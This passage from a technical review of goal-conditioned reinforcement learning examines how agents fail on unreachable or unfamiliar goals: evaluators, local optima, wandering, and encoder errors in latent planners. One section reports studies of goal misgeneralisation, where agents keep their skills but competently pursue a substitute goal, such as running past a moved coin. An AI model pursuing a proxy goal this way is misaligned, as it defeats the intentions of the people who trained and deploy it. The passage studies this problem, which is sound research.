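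LEAP, one of the planners they tested, already had a partial defence. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) introduced LEAP and noted that its value function predicts reachability sensibly only for goals that resemble its training states. Searching directly over images produced invalid subgoals, so LEAP searches over short codes, which a second network turns into images, and penalises codes that are unlikely to give a realistic image. This helps against impossible subgoals, but it doesn't rule out realistic ones that can't be reached from the current state, such as a picture of the figure without its sword when the figure already has it.

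#### How the evaluator works

The evaluator of Zhao and colleagues estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a target. It outputs a probability for each number of steps from 1 to 15, and one more for everything beyond that, including never. For each recorded step from s to s′, training applies a simple rule:

steps from s = 1 + steps from s′.

The count at s′ is 0 if s′ matches the target, and infinite if the episode ends there without reaching it. When no step reaches the target, each update increases the estimate, so nobody has to label the target as unreachable. In the corridor, an initial estimate of three steps from cell 1 to cell 4 would rise to the last category in 13 rounds if the agent kept trying the closed door.

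An evaluator that predicts probabilities for different arrival times can work with several kinds of planner. An agent can judge an imagined next state by the probability of arriving in exactly one step, and a subgoal by the total probability of arriving within the number of steps it is willing to take. However, the last category includes both reachable targets 20 steps away and targets the agent can never reach, so the evaluator can't distinguish them without more categories.

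The other half of the design is the choice of targets for training:

- **50% from the same episode.** Many of these are close by and reachable, and accuracy matters most for such targets.
- **25% from other episodes in the same layout.** These include distant targets and real states that are out of reach, such as the shield-only state for a figure with the sword.
- **25% from the generator.** These include impossible states, which no recording can supply.

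#### What it changed

Zhao and colleagues trained agents on 50 fixed layouts for 1.5 million steps, then tested them on new layouts with less or more lava. In each test, the agent started far from the monster with neither item. The researchers added the evaluator to Skipper, a planner that links the generator's proposals into a graph and picks the best path through it. Errors in the estimated distances fell substantially for impossible targets and for real but unreachable ones, and they also fell for distant reachable targets. Skipper chose unreachable targets much less often, and its success rate in new layouts rose.

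The best training mixture depended on which mistakes were most common. For Skipper in the sword-and-shield world, drawing targets evenly from the same episode and other episodes gave the highest success in new layouts. In a simpler world, where the figure starts with both items and every real state stays reachable, an even split between the same episode and the generator did best. The 50/25/25 mixture is a compromise for designers who don't know which kind of target will cause mistakes.

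LEAP also improved, though it failed so often in the 12 by 12 sword-and-shield world that the researchers moved it to an 8 by 8 grid. A single bad subgoal ruins LEAP's whole plan, whereas Skipper can choose another path. A third agent, Dyna, uses its generator to imagine next states and trains its value function on them. It skipped an update whenever the evaluator gave the imagined state less than a 5% chance of being one step away. Skipping these updates made its values more accurate and improved its performance, so unreachable states can evidently damage the values as well as the plans that use them.

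Relabelling with later states misleads an evaluator about which states to reject, but it worked well for training the generator. A generator trained on later states proposed far fewer out-of-reach states than one trained on states from the whole episode or from other episodes.

These results all come from grid worlds, where a program can check exactly whether the agent has reached its goal. With camera images, designers have to decide how similar two states must be to count as the same, and if the threshold is too loose, near misses count as successes. Zhao and colleagues developed a similarity measure for DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images, but lacked the computing power to obtain full results.

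### Treating untried actions as failures

Another remedy is to train the network on artificial failures. Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) trained robots from camera images on an offline dataset in *Actionable Models*. For each recorded action, the training procedure also samples a different action and gives it a target of 0. It favours actions that the network currently rates highly, since the robot would choose those by mistake. The method assumes that a robot that departs from the recorded action will miss the goal, unless another trajectory shows otherwise.

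The procedure also draws goals at random from the whole dataset. If a piece of a trajectory doesn't end at the goal, the procedure uses the value at its last step in place of the missing reward, which allows stitching. If no trajectory leads on to the goal, the zeros for untried actions lower that value.

Without these invented failures, Q-learning with relabelled goals learned none of the four simulated tasks and had a 0% success rate on real robots, although the real dataset contained more than 800,000 episodes. Chebotar and colleagues explain that an agent that keeps practising collects real failures when it misses the goal it aimed for, but an offline dataset has no such attempts.

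They also tried pairing trajectories with random goals from elsewhere in the dataset and labeling those goals as not reached. The network then learned only the simplest task, moving a block, and did worse on it than plain imitation. A random goal image often shows a different scene, so the network can classify it as a failure without learning which actions work. The random goals in the corridor were not assumed to be failures, and their training target came from the network's own estimate at the next state.

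Random goals were still valuable for stitching. The real robots succeeded at placing an object in a container 66% of the time with random goals and 8% without them. However, these experiments tested only reachable goals. They show that the robots needed examples of failure in order to learn, but they don't measure how accurately the values identify unreachable goals.

The assumption behind the zeros can also make the method rate reachable goals as unreachable. If a goal requires an action that nobody recorded, the method lowers that action's value even if it would work. The resulting policy could still handle some objects absent from its data, such as a towel and a rubber cord.

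### Does disagreement reveal an unreachable goal?

Designers can train several value networks from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer but may disagree where they don't, so a large spread could serve as a warning.

Disagreement between networks can fail to reveal an unreachable goal. In the corridor, if five networks all learn plain distance, they all output 0.73 for V(4,1), and their agreement looks like certainty. Networks with the same architecture and training data are quite likely to make the same mistake. Reachable goals may also cause disagreement just because they are rare in the data. The spread of the networks' guesses is therefore only loosely related to whether a route exists.

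Yang and colleagues compared *SUN* with two exploration methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, that each train four value networks. AdaGoal picks the goal on which the networks disagree most, and DISCOVER adds the disagreement to the average value. In the two grid worlds with areas that can be out of reach, both methods picked unreachable goals more often than *SUN* did, and AdaGoal kept doing so throughout training. AdaGoal can keep picking an unreachable goal until every network has learned from enough failed attempts that the goal's value is zero.

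These two methods seek out disagreement to explore. A cautious agent would avoid it, but this comparison doesn't test how well that would work. The comparison shows that disagreement alone can't distinguish a goal that needs more practice from one the agent can't reach however much it practices.

### SUN

*SUN* picks exploration goals using a score, which is the value V(s,g) divided by the number of times the agent has visited g. A rarely visited goal scores high unless its value is low. Yang and colleagues prove that an unreachable goal always scores zero, because its value is zero under every policy.

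The proof assumes exact values. Suppose the agent in cell 4 has visited cell 1 once and cell 5 ten times, and its network values goals by distance alone. Dividing each value by the visit count gives cell 1 a score of 0.73/1 = 0.73 and cell 5 a score of 0.9/10 = 0.09, so the agent heads for cell 1, which it can't reach. The division makes the error worse because it favors rarely visited goals, whose values the network has had the least chance to correct.

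With learned values, *SUN* still picked unreachable goals about an eighth as often as a rule based on novelty alone, and its remaining mistakes came early in training. Its value network also trained on random goals, so the result is partly evidence that training on random goals helps.

*SUN* also checks whether the agent should drop its chosen goal. In a deterministic world, the true value of a goal rises with every step along the shortest route, so *SUN* replaces the goal if its value falls below what it was when the agent chose it. In the corridor, this works if the agent moves from cell 4 to cell 5, where the value of cell 1 drops from 0.73 to 0.66. If the agent keeps pushing against the door, it stays in cell 4 and the value stays at 0.73, so the agent would keep the goal until a random move or further training lowered the value. A stricter check could require the value to rise at every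 step, but chance events and small errors in the network would trigger it more often.

### Never visited or never reachable?

The maze example from the start has four kinds of unseen goal, and no remedy handles all of them. The east room requires stitching, the north room is reachable but absent from the data, the porch is familiar but unreachable, and the figure in the wall is impossible. The table's entries are inferred from how each method works, because no single experiment has compared all the methods on these goals.

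| Remedy | East room | North room | Porch | Figure in the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal differences with random goals | Covered | No training | Covered | No training |
| Negative actions (Chebotar and colleagues) | Covered | No training, value may be too low | Covered | No training |
| Evaluator (Zhao and colleagues) | Covered | May reject it | Covered | Covered if the generator proposes similar states |
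| Realistic subgoals only (Nasiriany and colleagues) | No effect | May exclude it | No effect | Mostly covered |
| Ensemble disagreement | Possible false alarm | Possible false alarm | No warning if the networks agree | No warning if the networks agree |
| *SUN* | Covered | Never a candidate | Mostly covered | Never a candidate |
| Survival correction (Li and colleagues) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

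It is hard to teach the evaluator that the wall is unreachable without also teaching it that the north room is. If a generator proposes both as targets, every update pushes the evaluator's estimates for both towards "never", because no recorded step arrives at either. Yet the north room is only a short walk away. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments continued to explore during training, so they could visit such a room and correct the mistake. An agent trained only on an offline dataset cannot.

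To accept the north room and reject the wall, a network has to generalise from other places, for example by learning that agents can walk through open doorways but not through walls. Training on many layouts can help, because a doorway the agent never used in one layout resembles one it did use in another. The sword-and-shield experiments offer some support for this. The agents had never visited the test layouts, so the evaluator had to judge targets there from what it had learned in the 50 training layouts, and agents that used the evaluator succeeded more often.

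## How does an agent act when given a goal it cannot handle?

A goal-conditioned policy always outputs an action, so an agent that can't handle its goal still acts. It may stop before reaching the goal, wander, stay in familiar places, repeat familiar behaviour, or complete only part of the goal. It may also competently pursue a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

### Trapped in a corner

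Errors in an agent's value estimates can make it stall on the way to a goal it could reach. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, studied this with agents that first explored without a goal, seeking actions for which their models predicted different outcomes. Each agent recorded 200,000 steps. The researchers then trained value functions on these recordings with TD3, a temporal-difference method. A quarter of the training goals were random states from the dataset, and the rest were later states from the same trajectory.

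They traced many failures to local optima, states from which every move looks like a step backwards. A state s* is a local optimum for goal g if

highest value of any state > V(s*,g) > highest value of any other state one step away.

Exact values have no local optima. The goal has the maximum value of 1, so it fails the first condition. At any other state s, the exact value V(s,g) is γ times the average value of the states the best action can lead to. That average is at most M, the highest value among the possible next states, so V(s,g) ≤ γM. If M is above zero, γM is less than M, so some next state has a higher value than s and must therefore be a different state. If M is zero, the goal is unreachable, and s and its neighbours all have a value of exactly zero. The second condition fails in both cases.

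Learned values can break this rule. Suppose an agent stands in a corner, and a wall two cells thick separates it from a goal three cells to its left. The shortest route is three steps up, three across and three down. A network that has learned distance without accounting for walls, with γ = 0.9, gives the corner a value of 0.9³ = 0.73, but the true value is 0.9⁹ = 0.39. The first step up lowers the learned value to 0.66, so an agent that maximises the value of its next state keeps pushing against the wall. The learned value doesn't rise above 0.73 until the seventh step of the route.

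A planner would have to look seven steps ahead to find that higher value and leave the corner. A policy trained to maximise its value estimate acts like a planner that looks one step ahead, so any local optimum can trap it. Bagatella and Martius therefore added a planner that used a learned model to look 15 steps ahead in most tasks.

For larger traps, they built a graph of up to 1,000 recorded states, where the strength of each link was the learned value of the short trip between two states. They kept only enough of the strongest links to connect the agent to the goal, then multiplied the values along the shortest remaining path. In the example, a graph of every free cell would keep the links of 0.9 between neighbours and drop the false link of 0.73 through the wall. The nine links on the path to the goal multiply to 0.39, the correct value. If the wall were so thin that the false link was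 as strong as the real ones, the graph would still include it.

| Task | Policy alone | With planning | With planning and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 14.4% | 30.1% | 70.5% |
| Pressing buttons in order | 26.7% | 23.2% | 41.0% |
| Pushing an object | 8.3% | 69.3% | 64.7% |
| Kitchen tasks | 11.0% | 37.9% | 36.5% |

Planning was enough for pushing, where routes are short, but not for the maze or the buttons. Bagatella and Martius also trained 30 sets of values per task and estimated how often each run passed through local optima too large for the planner to escape. Failed runs generally did so more often, most clearly in the maze, though the estimates were noisy.

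Agents stalled in the large maze even though every goal there was reachable, so stalling does not show that an agent has recognised a goal as unreachable. In the corridor with the one-way door, an agent in cell 4 asked to reach cell 1 would stall for the same reason, and planning would not help. If its values were exact, every action would have a value of zero, and the agent might as easily wander as stand still.

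Later work has found similar errors in other methods. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that one common method, trained in a maze, learned values that are too high for states that are close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by walls. Networks with more suitable built-in structure reduced this error. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) measures the problem by counting how often the learned value falls along an expert's route, since exact values never fall along the best route.

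Some stalls have other causes. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an ant stalled in a large maze, and the learned distance to the goal was also low in places the ant never reached. But the ant's policy did not take that distance as an input, and the paper draws no conclusion about what caused the stall.

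### Relying on a lucky route

In a stochastic world, an agent may keep choosing a route that worked by chance in the training data. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this a path mirage. One of their test mazes has teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, including one from which it cannot reach the goal.

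Suppose the other two exits are 10 and 100 steps from the goal, and a safe route takes 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, the teleporter's value is 0.42, the average of 0.90, 0.37 and 0, and the safe route's value is 0.61. But a network that learns mostly from the luckiest trajectories could estimate the teleporter's value at close to 0.90. The agent would then take the teleporter every time and reach the goal in at most two out of three runs.

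Bae and colleagues address this problem with a graph that penalises a route if any of its possible outcomes leaves the agent much worse off. This is cautious, since it can also reject a risky route whose average outcome is good.

### Wandering and falling back on habits

An agent may wander because its policy barely responds to the goal. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on relabelled goals at various distances. At test time, a perfect planner gave the policies only nearby subgoals, so the task was equally hard for all. Imitation policies trained on more distant goals still did much worse. Policies trained by reinforcement learning also did worse, but their performance dropped less.

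A distant goal often gives little information about what to do next. Suppose a robot moves three cubes to fixed places in random order. A goal image taken after one move shows which cube the robot picked up first, which is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of information. After two moves, either of the two moved cubes could have been first, so the image provides only 0.58 bits. After three moves it provides none, because every order ends in the same arrangement. A policy trained mostly on final arrangements therefore gains little from using the goal.

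Zhou and colleagues prove that when the goal provides little information and the values barely distinguish between actions, the policy that training aims for is close to the average behaviour in the data, whatever the goal. They also measured how much a small change in the goal changed the action, and found that training on distant goals made policies less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state, even when the goal was close. When they trained policies to match the sensitivities of a policy trained on nearby goals, performance improved across a suite of 16 environments, which suggests that low sensitivity to the goal is a cause of the failures.

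Training on random goals helps a value network learn that some goals are unreachable, but it gives a policy no information about which recorded action to copy. Zhou and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated goals lowered the success of every method they tested. Designers may need to train the value network and the policy on different mixtures of goals.

Agents can also stay in familiar territory because pessimistic training penalises unfamiliar actions, as probably happened to CQL+HER on the open plane, or because practice reinforces a habit. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes an agent that started with a bias towards moving right. Relabelling counts such moves as correct for the places they reach, so the bias reinforces itself. Penalising the agent whenever it missed the goal it was given stopped this reinforcement.

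A robot that makes steering errors can look much like one that cannot handle its goal. In *NavWAM* (2026), three methods each drove a real robot towards the same 24 goal images. NWM, which plans with a world model, failed 20 times. In 13 of those runs, the robot drifted away from the scene in the goal image and stopped or wandered elsewhere. In the other 7, it hit something or the operator stopped it for safety. The paper attributes the drift to heading errors that accumulate while the robot follows a plan without correcting it. OmniVLA, which follows short, direct trajectories, drifted only 3 times but had 7 collisions.

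### Stopping early or finishing part of the task

Some agents stop because they wrongly judge that they have arrived. *VLD* (2025) tested a policy guided by a learned distance between the current camera image and the goal image. In two sets of simulated buildings, 28% and 29% of its failures happened at a place that only looked like the goal. Time-outs made up another 71% and 62%, mostly because the agent got stuck exploring similar-looking but wrong areas. The learned distance tends to be low when two images share many features, which could explain both kinds of failure.

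An agent can also make the opposite mistake. *AnyImageNav* (2026), which combines several modules instead of using one learned policy, sorts 174 failed searches by cause. The agent stopped too early in 15.0% of them and reached the right area but rejected it in 7.5%.

Other agents complete only part of a goal. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) shows an agent that stopped with two of four boxes in place in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Another stopped with an object covering 32.4% of its target, when success required 80%. Both runs count as failures, as would a run in which the agent never moved. The agent's model sometimes predicted success for plans that then failed, which may be one cause of stopping too soon. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common partial completion is.

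### Keeping the skill but changing the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, and always placed the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

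The agent's policy and value function had learned different wrong goals. The values were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it. Inferring the policy's goal from the value function would therefore have given the wrong answer.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from ordinary failure more precisely by requiring that the agent still be capable of the intended task. One agent in the paper had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner competently and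 scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly.

Ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues a substitute for the intended goal when situations that distinguish the two are rare, because the agent then loses almost no reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains agents to minimise their worst shortfall from the best possible reward. This made the problem less common but didn't eliminate it.

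### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's behaviour from its training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object in randomly generated mazes, and another 190 with a decoy object in some of the mazes. The goal objects combined three colours with four shapes. Some agents trained on one object, and others later trained on a second. Each agent then faced 276 new environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes.

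The agents mostly had consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted one score per object using three quarters of the object pairs. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features the new goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned the second goal's new feature less well.

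Their predictive model explains these last two effects by giving each feature a weight and treating an object's value as the sum of its features' weights. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed value. In this simplified example, that value is 1 and agents learn every feature equally fast.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
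| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so the second stage adds only 0.25 to each of its features. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would choose the diamond, even though it had most recently trained on a cross. The full model also estimates how fast agents learn each feature and how often they confuse one feature with another, using 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents.

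Given only the training history, the model correctly predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time. A version that used only the last training stage was right 77.3% of the time. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy only to 87.1%, so the order explained little of the variation overall. When Brown and Young excluded runs that reached neither object, accuracy was 79.0%.

These figures describe the agents that the researchers used to fit the model, but the model worked almost as well on others. Its prediction error was 0.151 on the full dataset and 0.153 on training histories not used to fit it, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. All the agents used the same type of network and the same training algorithm in one kind of maze, and each training history was run only once, so the particular preferences may not hold elsewhere.

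### What carries over to agents with a goal input

The agents in CoinRun and in Brown and Young's mazes had no separate goal input. They had to infer from rewards what to pursue, and several goals fitted their training equally well. A goal-conditioned agent receives g directly, and hindsight relabelling trains it on many different goals. This variety should help in the same way as moving the coin does in CoinRun, because a policy that always ran to the right would fit the data badly.

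The protection is weaker if the goals in the data all have something in common. If every recorded goal lies to the right, a policy can do well in training by moving right and ignoring g. The low sensitivity that Zhou and colleagues measured could similarly lead an agent to move competently to wherever the recorded trajectories usually went. The finding that some features matter more than others may also apply here. If a network responds mainly to shape, an agent given an image of a blue cross might go to a red one. These are predictions, since Brown and Young didn't test agents with a goal input.

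Better planning won't necessarily help, because it can make an agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a more accurate model of the world reduces incompetent behaviour but can increase goal misgeneralisation if the measure the planner optimises is biased.

### How common is each kind of failure?

There seems to be no published estimate of how often agents with a goal input competently pursue the wrong goal rather than simply fail. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. Brown and Young's agents had consistent preferences but typically didn't pursue most of the objects, so an agent can have consistent preferences and still fail to reach anything.

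The navigation studies don't settle the question either, because a robot that "drifts" could be lost or heading efficiently for the wrong room. Some of the failures at lookalike places in *VLD* could be competent pursuit of a wrong target, but the paper's categories don't separate these from mistaken decisions to stop.

Success rates don't distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that acts aimlessly. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this with scripted paths in a grid world, some heading for the goal's old location and others moving at random from an unfamiliar start. Their statistical test compared how well each path fitted an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fitted a fixed set of reactions to the surroundings. It put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 99.99% for the paths to the old location and 7% for the random ones. Success rates also count accidental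 successes by agents pursuing the wrong goal, as when a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin runs into it on the way to the end of the level.

A simple test would be to keep the start fixed, change the goal, and record the agent's path as well as whether it succeeds. An agent that goes to the same place every time is probably following a habit. If it stops at a different wall for each goal, always close to the goal in straight-line distance, it is more likely stuck in a local optimum.

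## What happens when a planner's encoder has never seen the goal?

A latent-distance planner has no learned V(s,g), so it can't overestimate a goal's value the way a value network does. But it still relies on an encoder to embed the goal. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar goal to the embedding of a different place, a planner with accurate predictions and thorough search will take the agent to that place instead.

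### When a wrong vector matters

Let e(x) be the encoder's output for an image of state x, and ẑ(x) the vector that the world model predicts for a plan ending in x. The planner gives that plan a cost of ‖ẑ(x) − e(g)‖². In familiar states a good model predicts what the encoder would output, so ẑ(x) is close to e(x). The plan that really reaches the goal costs ‖ẑ(g) − e(g)‖², and the planner will prefer a familiar state x instead whenever

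‖e(x) − e(g)‖ < ‖ẑ(g) − e(g)‖.

For example, suppose a corridor has ten cells, and the encoder maps each cell to its cell number, except cell 8, which was missing from its training data and which it maps to 3. The world model has learned that a step to the right adds 1, so it predicts 8 for a step right from cell 7. If cell 8 is the goal, the correct plan has a cost of (8 − 3)² = 25, and a plan that stops in cell 3 has a cost of 0. The agent therefore walks to cell 3. The final cost is 0, as it would be after a success, so the failure can't be detected from the cost.

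The outcome depends on both networks, as the table shows for a planner that checks every cell.

| Encoder's output for cell 8 | Model's prediction for arriving in cell 8 | Where the planner stops |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 8 | Cell 8 |
| 7.3 | 8 | Cell 7 |
| 3 | 8 | Cell 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Cell 3 or cell 8, which both cost 0 |
| 50 | 50 | Cell 8 |

Errors smaller than half the gap between neighbouring cells do no harm. In the last row, even a very strange vector is harmless, provided that the model predicts the same vector on arrival and no other cell shares it. But the model can learn to predict that vector only from recorded arrivals in cell 8, and a dataset that lacks a state usually lacks arrivals there too.

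### A goal missing from 200,000 steps

In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in FourRooms, a 13-by-13 grid world. They trained an encoder and a world model on 200,000 recorded steps. Each run ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so no step started there.

The agent's position, as decoded from the encoder's vectors, was off by about 0.005 cells everywhere except at the goal, where it was off by 10.5 cells. The planner's success rate was 0.00. The usual measures of prediction and position accuracy still looked perfect because they used data from the same kind of runs as the training data, which never included the agent standing on the goal.

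The researchers then let the agent walk through the goal while it collected data. Success rose to 1.00 in every training run of both versions of the model, while the accuracy measures stayed the same. Because only the data collection changed, this is strong evidence about the cause, but it comes from one small grid world.

The encoder was probably so wrong about one cell, despite having learned all the neighbouring cells almost perfectly, because its first layer has separate weights for each cell. The input is a list of cells, each either on or off. If the goal stayed in the same cell throughout, the entry for "agent in this cell" was never on during the encoder's training, so the weights for that entry kept their random starting values, regardless of what the encoder learned about the neighbours. An encoder that applies the same filters across a whole camera image might make a smaller error.

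The planner also did worse than random movement, which reached the goal in 18% to 28% of runs in the paper's other tests in this grid world. If the model represents arriving at the goal as ending up 10.5 cells away, the planner may avoid the goal.

This result may not apply to latent-distance planners, because Li and colleagues scored plans by the position decoded from the predicted vector, not by the raw distance between two vectors. The recordings probably included arrivals at the goal, as the last state of a run. The world model could have learned from these to predict the encoder's odd vector for the goal, as in the last row of the corridor table, and a planner that compared raw vectors might then have succeeded. The planner would not have this advantage if the recordings never included the goal.

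A planner can also fail on goals that were in its encoder's training data. In the same paper, a planner for a simulated arm often did worse than random movement on such goals. The arm came close to the goal and then drifted away, which the paper attributes to an inaccurate world model. An agent with a wrong goal embedding would more likely head for the wrong place from the start.

### Push-T with unfamiliar arrangements

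Push-T is a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface. Maes and colleagues used it in May 2026 to test three planners trained on the same expert recordings. LeWM and PLDM learn their own encoders, while DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder pretrained on other images. The start and goal images in each test come from a single recorded trajectory, 25 steps apart, and the planner has 50 steps, so every goal is within reach. The original Push-T tests in *DINO-WM* (2024) also used goals reachable within 25 steps.

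The first row below uses expert recordings. All the other rows use recordings of an agent that moved at random.

| Start and goal images | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random movement, usual appearance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Agent's colour changed | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour changed | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour changed | 6% | 6% | 10% |
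| Agent's size changed | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size changed | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Agent's shape changed | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape changed | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWM's score falls from 94% to 50.8% when the starts and goals come from random movement instead of an expert, even though the physics, the appearance and the number of steps to the goal stay the same. Random movement leaves the agent and the block in arrangements that an expert would seldom produce. This drop is the most relevant result here because the goals are ordinary and reachable but lie outside the training data. However, the starts are unfamiliar too, and the world model has to predict from them, so the encoder may be only partly responsible.

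Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel-v1*, had reported an even larger drop for DINO-WM in February, from 94% on expert recordings to 12% on random ones. That paper listed DINO-WM's scores under changed appearance below the 94%, which makes a new colour seem to cause a very large drop. The May paper gives the same thirteen scores but compares them with the 20% from random recordings. They average 13%, so most of DINO-WM's drop came from the unfamiliar arrangements, and changes of appearance had little room to lower the score further.

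Appearance clearly mattered for the other two planners. Across all thirteen changes, which also include angles, positions and speed, LeWM and PLDM each averaged about 19%, down from 50.8%. The individual scores are less reliable because they are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts per test. With that few attempts, a planner with a true success rate of 20% can easily score anywhere from 10% to 30%, so the table doesn't show whether colour matters more than size. PLDM scored 52% with a changed agent shape, well outside that range, so it seems to tolerate this change.

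Some of the changes were irrelevant to the task. A green outline marks a standard target position, but in these tests the goal image defines the target instead. Changing the outline's colour still lowered LeWM's success rate to 14% and PLDM's to 10%. LeWM still worked with backgrounds that were nearly white or tinted green, but its success rate fell sharply with most other colours. Maes and colleagues suspect that it relies on particular colour contrasts more than on the geometry of the task.

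### Changing both images or only the goal

Each change lasts for a whole episode, so it affects the current image as well as the goal image. The tests therefore don't isolate errors in the goal embedding.

A new background could be easier for a planner to handle in both images than in only one. Suppose the background adds the same vector c to every embedding, and the world model preserves c in its predictions. If both images have the new background, the planner compares ẑ + c with z + c, and c cancels out. If only the goal image has it, the planner compares ẑ with z + c, and the error remains. Since success fell sharply even with both images changed, the effect on LeWM and PLDM must be more complicated than a constant shift that the world model preserves.

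A mismatch between the goal image and the robot's camera image could easily arise in practice, for example if a user photographs the goal in daylight and the robot works under a lamp. A planner that passed all the Push-T tests could still fail then.

### Why low prediction error isn't enough

Researchers often judge a world model by its prediction error, the squared difference between the vector it predicts and the vector the encoder later outputs. Maes and colleagues checked whether this error separates successful plans from failed ones. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings: the expert training data, new expert data, random movement, and random movement with every aspect of the scene varied. Average error rose from one setting to the next. But within each setting, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, for both LeWM and PLDM, so the error for a particular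 attempt was little help in predicting whether it would succeed.

One reason may be that the prediction error is measured against the encoder's own output. If an encoder gave nearly the same vector to every image with a red background, the next vector would be very easy to predict and the error would be close to zero. But the planner couldn't choose between plans, because they would all appear to end in the same place.

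A planner also needs the model to predict different outcomes for different actions, and training for low prediction error doesn't guarantee this. In FourRooms, Li and colleagues added 30 cells that moved regardless of what the agent did. The average distance between predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, even as prediction error kept improving. In 17 of 36 runs on the Atari game Freeway, where traffic has a similar effect, the version of the model with the lowest error made predictions that barely depended on the action.

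A more direct test is to decode the goal embedding itself and compare the result to the goal's true position. This test would have exposed the FourRooms error immediately. It requires a known position and a reliable decoder, which are easy to get in a simulator but harder to get for a user's photograph.

### Planners and policies on new layouts

Planners have no clear advantage over goal-conditioned policies on familiar data. In Maes and colleagues' tests on expert recordings, goal-conditioned behaviour cloning scored 75% on Push-T, while the three planners (LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM) scored between 78% and 94%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, behaviour cloning scored 84%, ahead of LeWM and PLDM and just behind DINO-WM's 86%. The tests with changed colours and shapes covered only planners, so they don't show whether a policy would have done better.

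Sobal and colleagues compared the two approaches in their maze experiments, where only PLDM succeeded reliably on new layouts. They also trained each method on five mazes and tested it on mazes that differed from those five by more and more wall changes. The policies and HILP did worse as the differences grew, while PLDM held up.

PLDM's encoder had never seen those mazes either, since every image showed a new arrangement of walls. There are two possible reasons why PLDM still worked there but struggled in Push-T. The walls and the agent looked the same as in training, so only their arrangement was new. Training on several layouts also forced the networks to use the walls in the image, because the same movement could succeed in one maze and hit a wall in another.

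The planning procedure also differed. In the mazes, PLDM summed the distance to the goal over every predicted step and normally replanned after each real step. In Push-T, the planners carried out all 25 planned steps before getting a new observation, so they had little chance to correct a mistake. With so many differences, we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to the encoder.

The random-maze study by Abbasfar and colleagues didn't include PLDM, so it can't confirm the planner's advantage. But GCIQL and QRL did well in those mazes with a point when a graph supplied the route. This suggests that finding a new route at test time may matter more than measuring distance between embeddings. Sobal and colleagues tested only simple navigation, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to physical robots.

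### An embedding that predicts value but hides the action

A goal embedding can also lose essential information about goals in the training data. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this in hierarchical agents such as HIQL, whose upper policy passes each subgoal to the lower one as an embedding. These agents usually train the embedding to predict values.

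Suppose an agent stands at position s = 5 on a number line and can step left or right. Goals g = 4 and g = 6 are both one step away, so they have the same value. An embedding that stores only the distance |s − g| predicts every value perfectly, but the distance is 1 for both goals, so the lower policy can't tell which way to go. An embedding that stores s − g predicts values equally well and also gives the direction.

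Hyeon and colleagues measure the loss as

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z).

This is the information that the full goal G would still add about the best action A, for a policy that already has the state S and the embedding Z. If it is zero, the embedding is action-sufficient. They prove that for an embedding that predicts the value V perfectly,

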